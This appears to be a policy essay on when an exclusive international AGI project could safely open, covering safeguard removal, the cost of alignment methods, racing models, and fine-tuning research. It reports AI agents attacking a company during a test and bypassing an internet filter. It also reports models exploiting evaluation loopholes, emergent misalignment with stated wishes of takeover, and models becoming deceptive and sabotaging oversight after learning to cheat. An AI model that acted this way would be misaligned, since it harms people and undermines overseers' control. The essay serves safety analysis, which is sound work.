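Of the proposals for an exclusive project, the draft treaty that MacAskill published through Forethought comes closest to a technical standard that covers people who remove safeguards. Under its preamble, the new organisation's purpose is to build "safe, secure and beneficial AGI". MacAskill calls a model safe if the project has tested it extensively to minimise the risk of loss of control, and if it cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing novel bioweapons. He calls a model secure if nobody can steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack, and nobody can realistically alter it into an unsafe model.

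Together these definitions require the model to keep its protections after someone tries to remove them. A replication by friendly teams could not show this. The word "realistically" implies that enough effort might still succeed, but MacAskill does not specify how much effort that is or who would judge it.

These terms govern what the project builds, and MacAskill did not write them as a test for opening. He sets a different condition for members that want to train their own models above 10^27 operations. They must get the organisation's approval and accept oversight to verify that their models are not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. A member could meet this condition with a model whose safeguards anybody could remove in an afternoon.

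Governments could still use the definitions for a first test. They would suit a decision to release the project's weights, because examiners could attack that model and measure its tamper resistance. They are harder to apply to a decision to let others train their own models, since each adopter would produce a new model and the project cannot vouch for what the adopter puts into it.

### When there is nothing to remove

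A malicious operator needs to remove a safeguard only if it gets in the way. An AI that simply does what its operator asks has no such safeguard, which is the bad principal problem again. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, by alignment researcher Seth Herd, describes what could happen when many operators have such systems.

Herd expects the first aligned AGI to follow orders, because that seems easier than giving it good values and because the people in charge of such projects like power. The first group to have one could try to stop everyone else from building more, which is known as a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly slowly, that attempt would be risky or bloody, so he thinks the group may hold back. More and more people would then control systems that can improve themselves. Any of them could order a system to hide, build up its intelligence and weapons, and strike, and whoever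 attacks first probably wins. Decent people will hesitate to give such an order, so Herd fears the most vicious operator will move first.

A commenter pointed out that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could also win by acting first, which makes the pivotal act look easier than Herd had said. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, that people would therefore put it off, and that the worst actor might carry it out. He also noted that the world has survived the nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine participants. In a later edit, he concluded that a handful of governments with such systems could probably coexist for a while, though not indefinitely, and that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before it spread.

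This is an informal post, and it depends heavily on the assumption that attackers have a large advantage over defenders. Herd says he knows good arguments that the scenario isn't inevitable. But a reader can reject most of the scenario and still accept that a perfectly obedient system offers no protection against its own operator. Such a system would pass a trial in which skilled attackers try to make it disobey.

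To cover this case, the tests would have to show that the system refuses catastrophic orders even from its legitimate operator. MacAskill's definition of "safe" could be read to require this, if an adopter can itself count as a rogue actor. He also wants constraints, settled by a two-thirds vote, that prevent the project's AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But after opening, an adopter that trained its own model could choose its own constraints.

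Once the method does produce refusals, a malicious operator has something to remove, and tamper resistance becomes important again. But a system that refuses some orders may be harder to correct if its developers chose the wrong limits. One commenter on Herd's post wanted to give AI an artificial conscience so that it would not take part in atrocities, but another worried that nobody could reverse a mistake in its values. Any standard that covers adopters who remove safeguards would have to specify which orders the system must refuse no matter who gives them, and which corrections it must still accept.

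Herd hopes that the first people to control AGI will declare a global moratorium and share the benefits widely. So his scenario is a reason to fear opening, but it gives little support to the idea that a stricter replication test would make opening safe.

### Adopters who can train their own model

A more basic objection is that tamper resistance cannot stop an adopter who trains its own model without the project's method. If every dangerous adopter could do this, making the test cover adopters who remove safeguards would delay opening without preventing any harm.

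The strength of this objection depends on how many adopters can train such a model and how many can only modify one. Heim estimated that about 30 could train a leading model, and fine-tuning takes far less computing power. Suppose that 1,000 further organisations could modify a released model but not train one, and that each of the 1,030 has a 0.5 per cent chance of wanting an unprotected system and getting it. The chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. If tamper resistance stopped all of the 1,000, the chance would fall to about 14 per cent. The 1,000 and the 0.5 per cent are again made-up numbers, and perfect tamper resistance is a generous assumption. But even if the objection is entirely right about the 30, there can still be a good reason to protect the model from everyone else.

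An adopter that skips the whole method also risks getting a system that disobeys it. A malicious but rational operator would presumably want to keep the parts that make the system follow orders and leave out those that make it refuse. It is an open technical question whether the project can find a method in which the two are hard to separate. If it can, leaving out the refusals would become harder even for a state with its own chips. If it can't, governments would need controls on training runs for these adopters, whatever the replication trial had shown.

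### Substitutes and the OxyContin reformulation

Even people who cannot train a model might get around a protected one by using something else. There is an unusually well-studied example in drug policy. The prescription painkiller OxyContin releases its dose over about twelve hours, but people who misused it could crush the pill and take the full dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, made this safeguard more tamper-resistant by replacing the pill with one that was hard to crush or dissolve.

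Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states before and after OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, expecting the largest effect where misuse of the drug had been most common. Before 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same trend in states with high and low misuse. From 2011, they rose faster in the high-misuse states. For every percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extrapolated nationally, this suggests that the reformulation may explain as much as 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Self-reported OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 per cent from 2010 to 2014, but the researchers found no net effect on overdose deaths.

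Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached a similar result from the timing in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They used a statistical method to find when trends changed in monthly data. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month of the switch, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a downturn in consumption that quarter, which makes a general crackdown a less likely cause. They found one additional heroin death for each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

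Not everyone accepts that the reformulation was the main cause. Alpert and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Compton and others, who pointed out that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007, but answer that it doesn't explain the sudden change in 2010. The long-run effect is less settled. In an article by the American Economic Association, Alpert cautioned that the new pill might still prevent people from starting to misuse opioids. Powell and Pacula later found that, over a longer period, the reformulation had led illicit drug markets to grow and evolve (*The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, 2020).

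Anyone who had tested only how hard the new pill was to crush would have called it a success. Certifying that an AI model resists tampering would be the same mistake if an equally capable, unprotected model were available elsewhere, because adopters who want to remove safeguards would use that model instead.

But this objection has less force before the first opening than in today's market, because exclusivity may mean that no equal substitute exists. The opioid data partly support the idea that the availability of substitutes matters. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose most in states with both better access to heroin and heavier use of oxycodone, OxyContin's active ingredient, although deaths rose substantially everywhere. On this view, the first system to leave the project matters most. If removers can easily strip its safeguards, it becomes the substitute for every better-protected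 system that follows, and there would be little point in adding tamper resistance later.

The reply works only for harms that require the project's level of capability. Someone might also steal the project's weights or secretly train a rival system before opening. Once opening allows others to train, the advantage begins to shrink, since an adopter may eventually build an equally capable model without the safeguards. This could happen sooner if demand for such models attracts suppliers, as demand seems to have done in the drug market. Governments that rely on tamper resistance would therefore need to estimate how long such a model would take to appear and what other defences they could have ready by then.

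## The case for covering adopters who cut costs

Most companies that drop a safeguard would do so to save money, not to cause a catastrophe. Under the middle position, proof must show that the alignment method still works under ordinary commercial and military pressure, but not that it withstands someone who wants a dangerous system.

The test therefore depends largely on whether the method is cheap enough for competitors to keep using it. Ten laboratories might reproduce the project's results perfectly on double the usual training budget, then all drop the method within a year of opening. Nobody seems to have proposed such a test for ending a monopoly, so the arguments for it come mostly from models of AI races and from factory safety.

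### What alignment costs a developer

Alignment cost is the difference between the best system a developer could build without the method and the system it gets by applying the method, given the same budget and schedule. One way to write it is

A = p·ΔC + v·ΔQ + d·ΔT + w·ΔH.

Here ΔC is the extra computing power for training and running the system, ΔQ is the lost performance, ΔT is the delay and ΔH is the extra staff time. The factors p, v, d and w convert these into money, and they differ between adopters, so a method that is cheap for one adopter can ruin another. A month's delay would be very expensive for a start-up that is running out of funds, whereas a health ministry might hardly notice it.

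A developer can often make up for lost performance with more computing power, so an examiner should count either the lost performance or the extra computing power, not both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that some design choices may improve both safety and performance, so the net effect can also be a gain. It recommends measuring the tradeoff in a setting as close to real deployment as possible.

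Researchers usually measure only the lost performance. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the "safety tax" on a model's reasoning as

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)),

where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model afterwards. If the score falls from 60 to 53, the tax is 7. If the score rises, the tax is zero. Computing power, delay and staff do not enter into it.

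Lost usefulness is also only one factor in whether a developer adopts a safety measure. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats it as an important predictor of political feasibility, but perhaps not the main one.

### How competition sets the affordable price

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

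In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. All the danger in it therefore comes from teams that skimp on safety, not from teams that want harm.

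In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and every team chooses the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

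ε·s·e/µ = ε/n, so s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. When µ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would from the largest possible lead in capability. Two fully hostile teams would each choose s = 1/2, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance rises to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

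| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity.

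Extra teams usually add risk, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model has a fixed price for safety, but a small change brings in alignment cost. Let full safety take k points off a team's score instead of one, so that the score is c − ks. Dividing by k shows that this is the same race with µ/k in place of µ. If nobody knows any capability, all the teams choose full safety when

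k ≤ µ/(en).

For five fully hostile teams and µ = 1, the method can therefore cost at most a fifth of what safety costs in the original model. For thirty such teams the limit is a thirtieth, but it rises to a third if enmity is only 0.1. A method whose cost is low enough for two rivals may be far too costly for dozens, and reducing enmity between adopters can help as much as reducing the method's cost.

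The risk can also rise as teams learn more about capabilities. If k is exactly a fifth, five hostile teams run no risk when no team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is about 17 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 39 per cent when every team knows all of them. A replication trial that published each team's performance would give the teams this information. Governments could keep the scores confidential, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the trial, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

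In this model, the race ends with the first AI, so only the winner's safety matters. After opening, the international project would already have such a system, so adopters might gain less from being next. But any adopter's system could fail, not just the fastest one's.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game chose between safe and unsafe development. They tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The evidence comes from an idealised game rather than from companies, but it suggests that a trial in which each team works alone would miss much of the pressure to cut costs.

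### When a better method leads to more risk

In the modified race, a cheaper method never makes the winner less safe. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe reached a less reassuring result with a model that Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains. Their model assumes that each level of safety limits the performance a company can achieve, so a company willing to accept more risk can build a more capable system, just as an investor who accepts more risk can seek a higher return.

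A safety breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance. If a company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a new method would cut this to 4 per cent, the company could keep the same performance and accept the lower risk. But if a rival is close behind, the company might instead build a more capable system that brings the risk back to 10 per cent, which is known as risk compensation. If every company did this, the deployed systems would be as dangerous as before, even though all of them used the method and every replication had succeeded.

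With seatbelts and bicycle helmets, risk compensation usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Competition makes the problem more serious for AI, where risk compensation can cancel the whole benefit, according to Modeling Cooperation. The danger is greatest when the safety improvement is small and companies already give up some performance for safety, because they have room to push performance further. Companies that don't care about safety may already have pushed performance so far that any further gain would be prohibitively expensive. They can't easily turn a safety improvement into more performance, so the improvement reduces risk. Total risk can even rise above its original level, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

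Under the middle position, governments would therefore need to know both whether adopters keep using the method and what they do with the safety margin it gives them. An enforced limit on capability after opening could act as a performance boundary, because it would prevent adopters from using the margin for more powerful systems.

Redwood Research describes an opposite effect. If extra capability brings diminishing returns, a reasonable developer in a hurry may respond to a capability gain by spending more on safety. Which effect is larger probably depends on how close the rivals are.

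Weak safety rules can also make AI less safe if they apply only to the specialists who adapt a general-purpose AI for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds this in a model of a regulator, those specialists, and the company that creates the AI. In the same model, appropriate standards for both the company and the specialists improve safety and performance. After opening, the project might supply an AI model for others to adapt, and governments that regulated only those adopters could then end up with less safety than they expected.

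### What safety training and monitoring cost today

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much safety training reduces the performance of reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. They trained it on one of two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. SafeChain responses contain long reasoning before the answer, while DirectRefusal responses contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new prompts.

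| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, which comes to at most six dollars at an assumed price of three dollars per chip-hour. An examiner who looked only at the training bill would think the method was almost free and miss the loss of accuracy.

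The loss in ability also varied between models. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one percentage point on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost eight points on the same test and became no safer. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own output. If so, an adopter that trains its own model can't assume that its loss will match the one the project measured.

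Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce this loss of reasoning ability, known as the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work that used shorter reasoning in the safety examples, and work that froze the weights most important for reasoning. Sun and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. At each training step, they calculate the change to the weights that would most improve safety and the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. They report better safety without a loss of general reasoning ability in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights.

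This supports the hope that competitors will keep a method if it doesn't reduce performance. But the mathematical guarantee strictly applies only to very small steps, and when the conflict is severe, little of the safety change is left. Sun and colleagues therefore favour reasoning examples that conflict less with safety. Their method also needs a strong second model to grade answers and a supply of reasoning tasks, so adopters may lose less performance but need more computing power and staff.

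Monitoring a model's written reasoning has a different kind of cost, because a model that is easier to monitor can be more expensive to run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a choice between a larger model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer. The two can be about equally capable, but the smaller one is easier to monitor and uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax".

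For example, if the cost per word is proportional to the number of weights, a small model with a quarter of a larger model's weights that writes six times as much text would cost about 1.5 times as much per answer. A company pays for safety training once per model, but it would pay this tax on every answer, so it would always be tempted to switch to the larger model. However, developers don't yet seem to face a further tradeoff in training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not materially reduce monitorability.

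These measurements are all of today's models, whose safety training mostly taught them to refuse harmful requests. That is a small part of alignment, and nobody knows what it would cost to make a much more capable system accept correction. So governments can learn from these measurements how to measure alignment cost, but not what the project's method would cost.

### What developers did in 2026

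In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the racing model with public capabilities, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. The new policy still includes precautions such as safety roadmaps and risk reports, but it makes delay, the most expensive precaution, depend on Anthropic's rivals.

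Later that year, the leading companies did accept delays. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding incidents of its own.

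In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around an internet filter during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported a broader pause in training the company's most capable models. OpenAI also shelved a new model it had planned to release publicly in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

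The pauses are evidence that competitors will sometimes give up time for safety. But both companies paused after serious incidents, and in the same summer, so neither fell behind the other for long. An adopter deciding whether to skip the last month of testing would usually have no such incident to justify the delay.

Some of the cooperation was explicitly mutual. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators in September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). This fits the race experiment, in which people responded to their opponent's behaviour. Developers may be willing to accept the burden of alignment if their rivals accept it too, even if they would not accept it alone. A trial that measured only the burden on one team could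 therefore make a method look less sustainable than it is.

### A factory standard that tests incentives

Designers of industrial machines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many machines have a guard with an interlock, a device that prevents dangerous movements while the guard is open. Workers sometimes tape down the interlock's switch or remove it so they can keep working with the guard open. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlock design, includes measures against this kind of bypassing, which it calls "defeat".

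ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013) requires designers to guard interlocks only against defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which means by hand or with readily available objects such as screwdrivers, coins, adhesive tape, string and spare keys. Designers need not plan for someone who builds special equipment to get past the interlock.

The standard also has a method for assessing how strongly people will want to defeat an interlock. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from an interlock manufacturer, describes the method in four steps. The designer applies the basic requirements and then asks whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat the interlock. If so, the designer tries to remove the reason, for example by adding a special mode for changing tools or finding faults. The designer must make defeat harder only if a reason remains. Görnemann (2016), in *Design and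 Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119*, lists ways to do that, such as hiding the switch, mounting it out of reach or fixing it so that workers can't detach it.

The emphasis on motive in ISO's *Safety of machinery* seems to have grown. The 2013 edition has a chapter on designing "to minimize defeat possibilities". The corresponding chapter in the 2021 draft of the current edition (2024) was about minimising "the motivation to defeat".

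An equivalent test for an alignment method would start with the tasks for which an adopter's staff would want to turn a safeguard off, such as debugging or security testing. The project could offer a safe way to do each task, then measure what people would still gain by dropping the safeguard. An examiner would not need to find out whether any particular adopter was malicious.

A German study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. The resulting figure of 37 per cent calls for caution because later accounts disagree about what it refers to. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, gives it as the minimum share of stationary industrial machines affected, while KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives it as the share of protective devices that people had defeated.

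DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a lower estimate from a newer survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. Respondents thought that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines between 2020 and 2022, including 10 per cent permanently. The surveys differ too much to show that the standard caused the decline, and old machines stay in use for many years. But more than a quarter is high for an industry that had tested incentives for years.

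The newer survey also supports the economic explanation. Respondents said workers most often defeated safeguards during troubleshooting, set-up and repair, which guards tend to obstruct. In companies where managers tolerated the practice, safeguards were defeated on an estimated 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent where managers did not. A cheap method might therefore still fail at an adopter whose managers reward speed.

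### Telling cost-cutters from removers

A worker who tapes down a switch has a cost-cutter's motive, but he is a remover because he disables an existing safeguard. Similarly, two companies might deploy AI models that fail to refuse dangerous requests, one because it shortened the safety training and the other because it fine-tuned the refusals away. The models could look identical from outside. Inspecting large training runs might reveal the shortened training but would probably miss the fine-tuning. If nobody can tell the two apart, a standard that covers one and excludes the other may seem unworkable.

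This objection is stronger against a rule that punishes individual adopters than against a trial. A trial has to predict how many adopters would drop a safeguard under pressure. Examiners can do this without knowing anyone's motives, by measuring what an adopter gains from skipping the safety work or from removing the safeguard later. If fine-tuning away the refusals restores ten points of accuracy for a few dollars, ordinary cost-cutters will probably do it. The middle position must then require at least enough tamper resistance to make this unattractive, much as ISO 14119 covers the use of coins and tape to defeat safety interlocks.

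Lowering the cost of alignment would also make it easier to tell malicious adopters from those who cut costs. Suppose two of 100 adopters want a dangerous system. If the method is expensive and 40 of the others drop it to save money, 2 of the 42 systems without safeguards belong to malicious adopters. If the method is cheap and only one of the others drops it, 2 of the 3 do. Inspectors would then have far fewer cases to investigate and more reason to suspect each one. However, the two malicious adopters would still have their systems, and they could still claim that they skipped the safeguards to save time.

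Military pressure is harder to fit into this scheme. A defence ministry may want its model to help plan attacks. If the safeguard makes the model refuse, the refusal is itself the lost performance, and better training would not reduce that loss because the ministry wants the refusal gone. The ministry might regard removing the safeguard as ordinary procurement, even if neighbouring countries saw it as sabotage. Governments that adopted the middle position would have to agree beforehand on which military uses the safeguards should permit. Otherwise, the standard would exclude some of the adopters with the strongest reasons to remove safeguards.

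## How safeguards are lost, by accident and on purpose

Adopters can remove safeguards deliberately, as a defence ministry might to stop a model refusing certain requests, or lose them by accident while teaching a finished model something new. What the proof can reasonably cover depends on whether inspectors can tell accidental losses from deliberate ones, and on whether anything can stop an adopter who is determined to remove a safeguard. Researchers have studied both questions mainly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and change.

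### Harmless training that weakens safety

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless and the user means well (*Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!*). Organisations routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, so they could be weakening safeguards without noticing.

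Fine-tuning does not protect the weights that produce refusals, and the refusals may already be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Qi's group, which found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

The size of the accidental loss varies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5 per cent in models that use all their weights for every word. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the worst case instead. They modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored each from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. For each model and type of modification, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the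 model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

The model Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on this scale after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. An honest team could get 0.35 with unlucky settings but should not expect it. Deliberate removal still did much more damage than the worst accidents.

An adopter's intent is harder to infer from its records. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on encyclopedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. They had earlier suppressed dangerous biological knowledge in some of these models by training the finished models further, and the fine-tuning quickly made that safeguard ineffective. They point out that this attack is exceptionally easy because it needs no specialised data. An inspector who finds only harmless text in the training records therefore can't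 conclude that the adopter meant well. Harmful examples would be much stronger evidence of deliberate removal.

Protection against accidents is also easier to achieve than protection against removers. One published defence in the TamperBench comparison lowered Llama's average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious fine-tuning was 0.85 with or without it. This helps the case for testing only honest adopters, since they would need a more modest kind of tamper resistance. But to measure that resistance, the trial would need each team to adapt its model to some ordinary job after reproducing the alignment results, then run the safety tests again.

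Those repeated tests could be falsely reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A team might find nothing wrong because its model behaved better during testing.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues described a different kind of damage in *Emergent misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. Comparison models trained to write secure code did not do this.

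According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley's group found misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions and 6 per cent on 48 others. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because the group registered the 48 questions in advance, but picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour.

OpenAI researchers found the effect in many other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained comparison models on correct answers. They then asked each model 44 questions that might draw out bad intentions. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight fields led to broad misbehaviour, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who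 needed money quickly rob a bank.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result with o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. The model had only a score to learn from and no malicious text to copy, so they suspect that the training strengthened something the model already contained. When they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, they found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

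The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code, and a copy of each on secure code. Because secure code also lowered alignment somewhat, they measured the effect as the gap between the two copies. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting that alignment fell after training on insecure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion weights.

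Training on bad advice seems to do more damage than training on bad code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve models on reckless medical advice, and all twelve showed misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misaligned answers about 17 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the field. Models trained on well-behaved examples rarely gave such answers.

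Two of Schreiber and Goldstein's findings are worrying for an exclusive project, whose models would presumably be both large and well aligned. Larger models were damaged more, with a correlation between size and damage of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. Models that started out better aligned were also damaged more. But the correlation for code comes largely from the few models with more than 200 billion weights, and well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

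Rao and colleagues doubt that the effect is as robust as earlier work suggested. They trained one model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the quick recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the damage from insecure code. Given Rao's result, an honest team has reason to check whether that recovery also depended on superficial features of the examples before relying on it.

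An honest adopter is less exposed than these experiments might suggest, because most of the experiments used deliberately wrong text written by an AI. With ordinary text written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned beforehand. Stopping training early also helps, because models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven affected training runs, the researchers could stop before misalignment set in and still keep at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. With medical advice, misalignment set in much sooner, and they never managed to avoid it while keeping that much of the learning.

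### An obedient tool or a system with worse aims

Someone who removes an AI system's refusals presumably expects it to obey. If the removal also gave the system worse aims, it might deceive or harm the person who ordered the change. Governments could then no longer treat such removal purely as a misuse problem.

Wang and colleagues tested something close to this case, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7 per cent for misalignment on the 44 questions. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general malice. A model without refusals can therefore be a mostly obedient tool.

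After training on bad advice, the helpful-only model became broadly misaligned, about as badly as the version with safety training. But when the researchers rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. Safety training may give some protection against this kind of damage, at least when the later training uses rewards.

A model's aims can also worsen while it continues to refuse harmful requests. The model that Rao and colleagues trained on bad financial advice gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its response to harmful requests barely changed. In other models, both kinds of response changed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* examined which internal features changed most after harmful training. Most had no obvious connection with alignment, but in every model, features linked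 to manipulation and mockery grew stronger, while those linked to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant grew weaker.

None of this shows what happens to a model's aims when someone removes its refusals. The helpful-only model never had any to remove. Someone removing refusals would start from a model that has them and might train it on examples of harmful help, which could resemble the medical advice that damaged every model in Schreiber and Goldstein's test. But the bad advice in these experiments betrayed people who had asked honest questions, whereas the examples of harmful help would give users exactly what they wanted. Training on those examples could therefore teach a model to obey its user, rather than to harm its user as the bad advice could.

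Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry trying to reduce excessive refusals could accidentally create a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems, but they didn't test this. Hossain and colleagues measured whether modified models complied with harmful requests, and a fully compliant model would get the same high score whether or not it also deceived its operator.

A malicious answer to a test question also falls short of loss of control. Perhaps the most relevant result is from Wang and colleagues, who report that models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. An honest adopter could produce such a model by writing faulty practice tasks like those Anthropic found in its own training.

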